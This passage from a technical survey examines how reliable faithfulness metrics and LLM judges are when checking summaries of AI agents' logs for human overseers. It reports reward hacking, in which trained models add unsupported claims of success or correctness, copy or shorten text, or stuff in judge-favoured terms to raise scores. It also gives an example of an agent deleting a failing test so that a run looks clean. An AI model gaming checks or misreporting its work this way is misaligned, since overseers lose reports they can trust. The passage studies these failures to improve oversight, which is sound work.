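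The best average is only about four points above GPT-4's 2024 average on the ten datasets then in the benchmark, a small gain given how much language models improved at other tasks over the same period. Checking whether a source supports a claim may be unusually hard, but wrong labels would also lower scores. If 10% of the labels in each class were wrong, a flawless checker would score only 90%. On ExpertQA, a dataset of specialists' questions, all six leading published systems score between 59.0% and 60.6%, not far above guessing. Somebody would have to relabel a sample to find out whether the systems or the labels are at fault.

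Two metrics with the same balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set. Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev's score was lower than on the leaderboard, which may reflect the small sample, since its interval ran from 68.5% to 77.9%. But Jev marked 23% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. For an overseer who stops reading once a summary passes, this error rate should matter much more than balanced accuracy.

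How reliable a pass is also depends on how common unsupported claims are. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and rejects 77% of unsupported ones. Suppose these rates carried over to agents' logs, and 10% of the claims in summaries of those logs were unsupported. About 3% of the claims that passed would then be unsupported, or 0.6 on average in a summary with 20 passing claims. About two-thirds of the claims GauntletScore flagged would be false alarms.

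On AggreFact-CNN, where each item is a summary of several sentences, GauntletScore has the best score but rejected only 33 of the 57 unfaithful summaries. It therefore missed more than 40% of them, although 57 is too few for a precise estimate. One of its decision models rejected 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time.

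### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected harder and more recent cases. Ten LLMs from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had summarised the same short passages, and Bao and colleagues kept the passages whose summaries most often divided five popular detectors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, marked each suspect phrase and gave it one of three labels:

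- *Unwanted* means that the phrase contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true.
- *Benign* means that the passage doesn't support the phrase, but general knowledge or common sense does, and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary without any such phrase is *consistent*, and any other summary takes the worst label given to any of its phrases. By 2025 the benchmark had 750 summaries. Tamber and colleagues used the majority view of the annotators and counted 203 as consistent, 84 as benign, 67 as questionable and 396 as unwanted. About one summary in five was therefore in the grey area, labelled either benign or questionable.

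The best detector in the original test was GPT-4 Turbo, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. That figure is low partly because the benchmark was built from summaries on which detectors disagree, so some detectors must be wrong about each one. The benchmark therefore can't show how often detectors fail on ordinary summaries.

Scores also depend on how researchers treat summaries labelled questionable or benign. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent, and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out, and GPT-4o scored 62.5% with the same basic prompt, though the set of passages had also changed slightly. The best detector in Tamber and colleagues' tests was o3-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 68.8%.

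The same model reached 84.0% when Tamber and colleagues gave it nine other summaries of the same article, with the human annotations. This method, which they call FaithJudge, is useful for comparing summarisers on a fixed set of articles, but an overseer's log won't have other summaries that people have already annotated.

### Averaging bias

An annotator who applies the strict rule has to check every sentence of a summary against the source. This is tiring, so annotators may instead form an overall impression and pass a summary that is mostly right. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias.

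They looked for it in four benchmarks. The first was the CNN part of LLM-AggreFact, and the second was the rest of LLM-AggreFact, limited to items with at least two sentences. The third, DiverSumm, contains summaries of material such as government reports, scientific papers and meetings. The fourth, HaluEval, pairs news summaries with versions that ChatGPT altered to contain errors.

Since these benchmarks give one label per summary, Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models judge each sentence separately as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The judges were Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. For each summary, the researchers took both the minimum (the strict rule) and the mean of each judge's verdicts, then correlated each result with the benchmark's label. If annotators follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better.

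| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean correlated better | Minimum, Qwen3-32B | Mean, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

A large bias can produce only a small gap. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even though 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

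Zhang and colleagues then looked for actual mistakes. They picked out summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence, and reviewed up to 25 from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful on review |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
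| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the manager was six games from the title. Another credited a company the source never mentions.

Lenient metrics score better against labels like these. Suppose that, of 100 summaries, 60 have no errors, 20 have one unsupported sentence and 20 are mostly wrong, and that annotators label the first two groups faithful. A checker that accepts only the error-free summaries would accept 60 of the 80 labelled faithful (75%) and reject all 20 labelled unfaithful, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. A checker that allows one unsupported sentence would score 100%, because it accepts the same 20 faulty summaries as the annotators. This effect, along with noise in the sentence scores, may help explain why the mean sentence score worked better than the minimum when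 Laban and colleagues tested SummaC.

### How strong the evidence for averaging bias is

Inaccurate judges could produce the same correlations even if every annotator were strict, because their errors disturb the minimum more than the mean. Suppose that summaries have three sentences, that 80% of sentences are supported, and that annotators always follow the strict rule. Under the assumptions Zhang and colleagues use (errors strike sentences independently and equally often in both directions), the correlations would be:

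| Judge's error rate per sentence | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Even if the annotators are unbiased, the mean overtakes the minimum somewhere between 10% and 20%. Zhang and colleagues calculated this threshold as 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, while on the other two benchmarks the minimum should always do better. To estimate the judges' error rates, they labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark.

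All the estimates fall below the thresholds, but they are imprecise because there are so few summaries. Zhang and colleagues' own figures contradict their statement that the confidence intervals are below the thresholds too. On AggreFact-CNN, all five intervals extend past the 17.5% threshold, and the interval for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, runs from 4% to 22%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five extend past the 32.2% threshold.

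The two benchmarks with the clearest results are also the least suitable for the question. HaluEval's builders assumed that the original news summaries were faithful and the altered ones unfaithful, instead of labelling them by hand, so mistakes there are not evidence about annotators. In AggreFact-Other, most items are answers to questions, and automatic splitting broke them up so badly that the reviewers set aside 54% of the pieces as fragments or unclear. For two of the judges, a rule that passes a text if *any* sentence is faithful matched the labels better than the mean did. No annotator would follow that rule, so something other than averaging must be affecting the correlations.

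The evidence is mixed on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, which are closer to what an overseer would use. Only 399 of the 1,017 AggreFact-CNN summaries came from SummEval, which uses overall scores. Most of the others came from collections whose annotators had marked individual errors, which leaves less room for an overall impression to affect the labels. On DiverSumm, when Zhang and colleagues used the judges' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum did better for three of the five judges.

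The review percentages apply only to sentences that all five judges had rejected, not to all summaries labelled faithful. Multiplying the two columns gives confirmed errors in roughly 1.5% of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 3.5% in DiverSumm. Those figures are probably too low, because reviewers never saw an error if even one of these fairly weak judges missed it. On the other hand, the reviewers were the researchers themselves and could tell which sentences the judges had rejected. Some confirmed errors were only stray web text, such as an invitation to click for more football news. In DiverSumm, reviewers confirmed errors in 5 of 10 sentences, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

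A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took two other datasets with human labels for each sentence, TofuEval and MSumBench, and split each sentence into about five smaller claims. For every judge on both datasets, the mean of the claim verdicts matched the sentence labels better than the minimum did, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval. The researchers report no error rate for the judges on these smaller claims, so the threshold problem remains. But when they checked ten suspicious sentences from each dataset, they confirmed errors in four from one and five from the other. One sentence said a resolution had unanimous support, where the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Annotators evidently miss some small errors in mostly correct text, but nobody yet knows how often.

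### Noise or an unsettled concept

If annotators disagree, at least one of them may have made a mistake, or the definition may not settle the case. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each accepts 90% of summaries, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

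FaithBench provides evidence of both kinds of disagreement. Its annotators first worked alone and then discussed their differences. Before discussion, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, and discussion raised it considerably. A disagreement is probably noise if it ends when someone points to the relevant line. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced people miss hallucinations.

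Other disagreements remained after discussion, and the annotators were free to keep their views. Agreement was 0.75 on the consistent and unwanted summaries but fell to 0.58 when the benign and questionable ones were included, with benign counted as consistent. More careful reading would not resolve these cases, because people disagree about how far a summary may go beyond its source. Since the figures seem to have been calculated after the discussion, they overstate how closely a new annotator working alone would agree.

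*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for suspect items in fact-verification benchmarks, which produced one dataset with corrected labels and another containing only ambiguous items. Human annotators found 159 of the suspect items ambiguous and attributed only 68 to mistakes by the model that had checked them. A developer can learn little about a metric from its "errors" on ambiguous items.

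Annotators can agree closely on a precise criterion even if it is the wrong one. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether answers to questions were factually correct, and two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81. No automatic method agreed with the human labels as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. For most combinations of automatic judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct rather than whether a reference answer supported it. Under the reference-answer prompt, the judges had penalised true additions, so their lower agreement came partly from answering a different question from the annotators.

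People may find it even harder to agree on what a summary should contain. When Zhou and colleagues judged the key facts that Gemini 3 Pro had rejected, kappa was 0.60 overall and 0.45 for customer-service conversations, though they judged only the doubtful cases.

### Which summaries LLM judges find hard

A judge that agrees with people on average may still struggle with different summaries than they do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 17 open-weight models and the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and the models rated the summaries on the same scales.

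Cong and colleagues used a model from educational testing that separates the quality of an essay from the strictness of its examiner. It predicts the odds of a rating of *c* + 1 over a rating of *c*:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The terms stand for the summary's overall quality ($\theta_i$), the rater's strictness ($\rho_r$), how hard it is to score well on dimension *d* ($\delta_d$) and how hard it is to move up from *c* ($\tau_c$). A summary counts as hard to judge on a dimension if the actual ratings are far from those the model predicts. They fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings.

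People's and LLMs' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.09. When only the experts and the seven largest judges were included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. A team that used people's hesitation to decide which summaries to keep away from an LLM judge would therefore mostly choose the wrong ones.

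The gap was widest for consistency, the dimension closest to faithfulness. The LLMs' ratings were hard to predict for 75% of summaries, compared with 51% for people (the cutoff was each group's own median across all dimensions). For coherence, the LLMs' ratings were hard to predict less often than people's, at 35% compared with 57%. The number of digits and negations and the length of the source were among the best predictors of which summaries were hard on consistency only for LLMs, although the predictions were only moderately better than chance. Agents' logs are long and contain many digits and negations.

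Ratings that are hard to predict aren't necessarily wrong. The model gives each summary one overall quality, so it predicts a high consistency rating for a well-written summary. If that summary contains an invention and every judge correctly rates its consistency 1, the ratings will be far from the prediction. Part of the result may arise because LLMs separate faithfulness from good writing more sharply than people do. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the longest prompt was under 700 words, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

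### Who could label summaries of agents' logs

FaithBench's annotators had trouble with sports reports because they didn't know the terminology of European sports, so Bao and colleagues removed those passages. Most of the remaining passages were at most a few hundred words long. A benchmark for oversight can't leave out technical material, because the metric has to handle it.

Suppose a summary of the billing log included the claim that the agent "fixed the rounding of invoice totals". An annotator who doesn't program would see an edit to the right file and a clean test run, and would probably accept the claim. A programmer would notice that the clean run came after the agent deleted a failing test, and would want to read the edit. Two programmers could still disagree about whether "fixed" means that the agent changed the code as requested or that the code now works. Engineers who know the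 software are best placed to label such claims, but their time is expensive.

Software can reduce how much annotators have to read. The FaithBench annotators used a tool that highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to a selected phrase, and Zhou and colleagues highlighted up to a quarter of each conversation for their annotators. Highlighting works when the support for a claim is in one or two places. Highlighted lines can't establish a claim such as "the agent changed no other files", because an annotator has to check the entire log to confirm that no other change appears.

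To reduce averaging bias, annotators could label each claim separately, name the log lines that support it, and finish labelling before discussing any claims with colleagues. Claims they still disagree about could keep a separate label, as in FaithBench. The number of labels needed is another obstacle. Suppose a metric catches about 77% of unsupported claims. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, a team would need around 270 unsupported claims. If one claim in ten is unsupported, the team would have to label about 2,700 claims, or some 120 summaries with 22 claims each. It would need more if errors cluster in a few summaries.

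## Whether scores respond to meaning, and how they can be raised artificially

Researchers can test a metric without labelling thousands of claims by making controlled edits to a text, because they already know how each edit should affect the score.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran tests of this kind on six metrics. QuestEval generates questions, SummaC (in its second version) is an entailment metric, and AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained checkers. UniEval uses a small language model to answer a yes-or-no question about the summary. ChatGPT-DA is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

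### Surface features and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace first tested how well a program could predict whether people had labelled a summary faithful without understanding its meaning. They trained a small neural network on surface features alone, such as how many word pairs the summary shared with the source, what proportion of its names appeared there, how many of its words were new, and how much shorter it was than the source.

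They then ran the network on other datasets and labelled a summary easy if the network classified it confidently and correctly, hard if the network was confident but wrong, and medium otherwise.

All six metrics separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the medium and hard ones. UniEval, MiniCheck and the LLM judge held up better, though their results also dropped on hard cases. This is unfavourable discriminant evidence, because surface features conflict with the human label on hard cases, and the scores partly followed the surface features. In the billing example, the false claim that the agent deleted `billing.py` consists almost entirely of words from the log, so a metric influenced by surface features would probably pass it.

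However, some of the drop comes from the way they selected the hard cases. Suppose the network agrees with the truth on 800 of 1,000 summaries, and annotators mislabel 5% of all summaries at random. The network will then appear to be wrong about 230 summaries, but 40 of those will have wrong labels. A flawless metric would score about 83% on these cases and 99% on the others. Because wrong labels are more common among the hard cases, the size of the drop is weaker evidence than the fact that some metrics dropped much further than others.

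### Corrections and harmless edits

A second test used summaries that people had found inconsistent with their sources and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A valid score should rise after the correction (a convergent prediction). Ramprasad and Wallace also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences, substituting synonyms or rephrasing a statement with a negative. These edits should barely change the score (a discriminant prediction).

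QuestEval failed the convergent half, because correcting the errors brought no meaningful rise in its scores. Several others failed the discriminant half. With SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore, some harmless edits changed the score more than a real correction did. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rephrased with a "not", even when they meant the same as before. Only the LLM judge did well on both halves. It scored corrected summaries higher and changed little under the harmless edits, apart from some sensitivity to negatives. (The rewriting model may have slipped in a few errors of its own, since Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked its work.)

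One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary. This raised the score on most of the metrics, often by as much as correcting the error did, even though the error was still there. Ramprasad and Wallace count this as a fault, but it is partly a result of averaging, because each added supported claim reduces the weight of the unsupported one.

### Adding sentences that say nothing

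Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores artificially. For each metric, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries. They pooled the results across metrics and took from them a short fragment that refers to the source but states nothing about it. They also wrote a full sentence asserting that the summary agrees with its source. They scored the fragment and the sentence separately, both alone and added to real summaries.

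On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the empty texts on their own scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. This increase was often larger than the difference between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones. A developer could therefore gain more on a leaderboard that uses one of these metrics by adding an empty sentence than by building a far better summariser. The LLM judge's scores hardly changed.

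Four published examples help explain the effect. Ramprasad and Wallace chose them because they were striking, so the size of the effect in them is not typical. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Metric | Original summary | Added text alone | Both together | Mean of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
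| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score equals the average of the two parts' scores. It is inflated because the checker scores text without content almost as high as possible, and averaging lets that score raise the summary's. Taking the minimum instead would have left the summary's score unchanged. For SummaC and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, so the added text must have had some further effect.

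The clearest discriminant failure in all the tests is that adding an empty sentence can raise a summary's score, although it cannot make the summary more faithful. In response to the objection that the metrics were never built for such odd inputs, Ramprasad and Wallace say that the metrics' developers offer them for any pair of source and summary. The objection is even weaker if someone trains a summariser on the score, because the summariser will then tend to produce whatever texts the metric overrates, including odd ones.

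### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

The LLM judge did best in all these tests, but its extensive knowledge of the world can affect its scores, which should depend only on the source. A small classifier has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each true claim comes with a false variant, and each article with an altered version that supports the false variant. GPT-4o-mini scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each article. It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The average gap between the two scores was also smaller with the altered articles.

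The score was meant to measure faithfulness but partly measured factuality. The effect was small, since the judge still ranked the two summaries correctly about 97% of the time. But an overseer usually compares a single summary's score with a threshold, and a smaller gap between scores can put a summary on the wrong side of that threshold even when the ranking is correct.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found far larger effects in a related task, in which 13 judges decided whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. Lee and colleagues replaced some references with a wrong name or term and told the judges to grade by the reference they were given. The judges should then have passed answers that matched the replacement and failed the originally correct ones. The table gives accuracy on a set of science questions, where the drops were largest.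 A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own beliefs, so the conflict with those beliefs, rather than the replacement itself, caused the drop. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

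Lee and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not solve this problem, but newer models did better in their tests. GPT-5 never lost more than three points on any of the four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost much less than the ordinary one. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it disagreed with human graders. It also suggests that the problem could be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 lost the most in another of the paper's tests of conflicting information. That is an inference from a different task, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge.

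This error is unlikely for most lines of a log, because they record facts that a judge has no prior knowledge of, such as how many tests failed in a particular run. It is more likely when the log records something unusual, such as a familiar command that behaves differently on one company's machines. Overseers have particular reason to care about unusual events.

### Tests of newer judges

GPT-4o-mini is more than two years old, and researchers have since built systematic tests for its successors. Many are metamorphic tests, which check only whether two scores relate as they should, so no text needs a known correct score. For example, a summary should not score higher after someone inserts a false date.

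*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automated the design of such tests. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 read a scorer's description, inferred what it should detect, and wrote edits to test that. For a toxicity scorer, one edit added a belittling remark without any swear words, which should not lower the score. GPT-5.2 then judged, by three votes, whether each test made sense and whether the edited text did what the test required.

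Ludwick and Hsiao tested five scorers, for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Of 133 proposed types of test, 77 survived the checks, and 31 of those exposed at least one fault, with faults found in every scorer. A type of test counted towards the 31 if a single case failed, so the figure doesn't show how common the faults are. No person checked the tests, so GPT-5.2 may have let through some that wrongly faulted a scorer.

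Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models acting as faithfulness judges by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, the collection of hard cases with human labels. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85. This agreement is good evidence for the method, so a team without labelled logs could use edits to choose between judges. However, it is evidence about how judges rank, not about whether any single verdict is correct.

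The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with a fixed set of edits, such as inverted meanings, paraphrases and changes of layout or length. The same comparison using this harness gave a correlation of only 0.10, and judges of very different quality all passed most of its tests. The harness supplied 55 usable cases, compared with 165 in the previous comparison, so chance affected its ranking more. Still, if weak judges pass these simple tests nearly as often as strong ones, passing them is little evidence that a judge is good.

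Judges can also respond to things outside the summary. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had LLM judges choose between a summary from a traditional program and one from a language model. They kept both texts the same but changed the labels saying which was which, or attached a credible but meaningless badge. The judges' choices and explanations shifted with the labels. Signs of length and confidence swayed the judges even when the summaries were identical. The shifts were much smaller when a judge first had to write down evidence from the source for each criterion, then score from those notes alone without revising them. The judges were assessing overall quality, so a judge asked only whether the source supports the summary might do better. Even so, it would be sensible to hide from the judge who or what wrote a summary.

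### Gaming by design and by training

Researchers call it gaming when a score rises without any improvement in the property it should measure. Ramprasad and Wallace gamed the metrics deliberately by looking for texts that would score too high. A vendor might do the same to sell a product.

Training can raise scores artificially without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for each input, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. If summaries with a reassuring last sentence score slightly higher, such sentences will become more common over thousands of rounds. Choosing prompts by score can have the same effect. A team that tries twenty prompts for its summariser and keeps the highest-scoring one may be keeping the one that benefits most from the metric's errors.

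*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum. For an output *y*, the judge's score is

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real quality, *B* is the effect of the judge's biases (for length or flattery, for instance) and ε is random noise. Gaming occurs when training increases the average of *B*.

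The formula suggests why the problem should grow as a summariser improves. Assume that the three parts vary independently and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.25 for bias and 0.25 for noise. If training favours high scores, each part contributes to a high-scoring output's advantage in proportion to its variance, so two-thirds of the advantage is real quality and one-sixth is bias. Once nearly all the summaries are good, the variance in quality might fall to 0.1. Real quality then accounts for only 17% of the advantage and bias for 42%. Noise accounts for the rest, but a model can't learn to produce it. A judge that was a good guide early in training can therefore become a poor one later.

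### Shorter, vaguer and copied text

Developers were using faithfulness metrics as training rewards well before today's agents existed. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers of BBC articles to maximise the probability, as estimated by an entailment model, that the summary follows from the article. A penalty kept each summariser close to the model it started from.

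Training with the reward largely worked for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. The entailment model accepted 64% of its summaries before training and 95% after. Human raters, who answered "no" for any slight unsupported detail, judged a sample on 100 articles and accepted 27% before training and 57% after. Both acceptance rates rose by about 30 percentage points, though the human rate remained far lower. The raters also thought that more of the new summaries captured the important content.

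Some of the gain came from including less information. Average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. In a version with a stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classification by the entailment model had changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27 the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader. One summary still included the arrest of two people but omitted that they were suspected of manslaughter. Any detail could be wrong, so a reward that only punishes errors favours summaries with fewer details. A model with 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human ones.

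The reward also couldn't correct errors that the entailment model didn't detect. Most of the remaining mistakes in the largest model's summaries were small additions, such as calling a man an ambassador when the article gave only his name. He was in fact an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect the entailment model accepted such additions because it relied on its own knowledge.

A 2026 experiment shows what happens when training pushes harder. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from a set of passages. The reward was the proportion of sentences in the answer that a version of MiniCheck found supported. Copied sentences have an advantage under this reward. If a proportion ρ of the sentences is copied, and copied and self-written sentences are supported at rates $s_c$ and $s_a$, then

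$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, annotators found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences were unsupported. At those rates, a model that wrote every sentence itself would score 0.878, and one that copied every sentence would score 0.981. A model could therefore raise its score by copying more, without becoming any more reliable in what it writes itself.

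The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, changed under three kinds of training. "Empty sentences" are those the checker accepts based on the question alone. The last column is the share of expected short answers that the model's text contained.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
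| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The second model's answers had shrunk from 74 words to 14, most of them copied, and contained far fewer of the expected answers, yet the reward alone would suggest that the model was nearly perfect. Each penalty blocked one shortcut but led to another. The penalty for copying, for example, produced a model that refused almost two-thirds of the questions.

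Copying does less harm in a summary of a log, because an overseer may welcome exact quotations. Shortening would be more serious, because a 14-word summary of a run with thousands of steps could be perfectly faithful but of little use.

Pham and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave credit to a sentence only if the model had written it itself, the passages supported it and the question alone did not. They also compared individual sentences with each other during training, so that a copied sentence could no longer benefit from the good ones around it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, among sentences the models wrote themselves, the median share that were unsupported fell by 38% and the median number that were supported rose by 46%. But the models also refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer and refusing would have been better.

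### Learning from two imperfect metrics

Because every metric makes mistakes, another approach is to train only on examples where several metrics agree. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two very similar summaries of each source. They ranked each pair for faithfulness using two metrics that take little compute, SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed, and used the rest to train the model to prefer the summary that both metrics ranked higher.

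They tested four models on news articles and Reddit posts. All four scored higher on AlignScore after training, which had not used that metric. On the news articles, BART, an older summariser, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while the newer models gained between 0.7 and 16 points. Discarding the disagreements raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five.

People did not check these gains. AlignScore is a separate model from SummaC, but both compare pieces of the summary with pieces of the source, and both gave higher scores to Ramprasad and Wallace's empty sentences. If two metrics share an error, the filter will keep the pairs in which both make it. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare overall quality, it chose the trained models' summaries over those from before this training in 39% to 51% of cases, and in less than half of cases in seven of the eight tests.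 The summaries it preferred contained more detail. Much like Roit and colleagues' models, the trained models had left details out, which reduces the risk of error.

### LLM judges as the reward

Most developers who need a reward for open-ended writing now use an LLM judge, and this includes developers of tools that condense what agents did. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summariser that gives agents a shorter version of their own history. During training, another model has to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary. An LLM judge scores each reconstruction for precision ($p_i$) and recall ($r_i$), and a deduction for length gives the reward:

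$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here Ω is the set of hidden parts, |*S*| the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ the longest length allowed and λ the weight of the deduction. An empty summary would score badly under this reward, so the reward avoids the worst result of the entailment rewards. But the judge scores the reconstruction, so an invented claim in the summary lowers the reward only if it introduces errors into the reconstruction. The reward also depends on the judge, and several 2026 reports describe what models learn when a judge decides their reward.

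The most relevant case is in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to simulate the environments agents work in. Given an agent's action, such as a terminal command, the model had to predict what the computer would return. An LLM judge rated each prediction on five scales, including format and factual accuracy. The model learned to add assurances that the operation had succeeded to the simulated output, and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

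The team took three countermeasures. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction by fixed rules, and its result made up a tenth of the reward. The judge's prompt also required an exact match wherever the command fully determines the output, so an added assurance would earn nothing there. Finally, software passed only the extracted prediction to the judge, so self-praise in the model's reasoning couldn't affect the score. The team didn't report how often the assurances appeared or how much they raised scores.

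The simulator isn't a summariser, but it produced an unsupported statement that the work succeeded, which an overseer might also find in a summary. The same pattern occurs in other tasks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a trained model began to claim in its answers that they were correct or met the grading criteria, and that the judge could give these answers high scores. When the researchers regraded 3,082 flagged answers and told the grading model not to reward such claims alone, the scores fell. At one late stage, the judge had given all eight answers full marks in 41% of the groups it compared, so its scores couldn't be used to tell good answers from bad in those groups.

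Scores can be gamed in this way without changing the model itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote another agent's prompt to improve its scores. Because the judge gave weight to certain terms, the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a passage full of them. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. The developers had also tuned the judge on 15 software directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories the agreement was 52%.

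### How far resistance to simple manipulations goes

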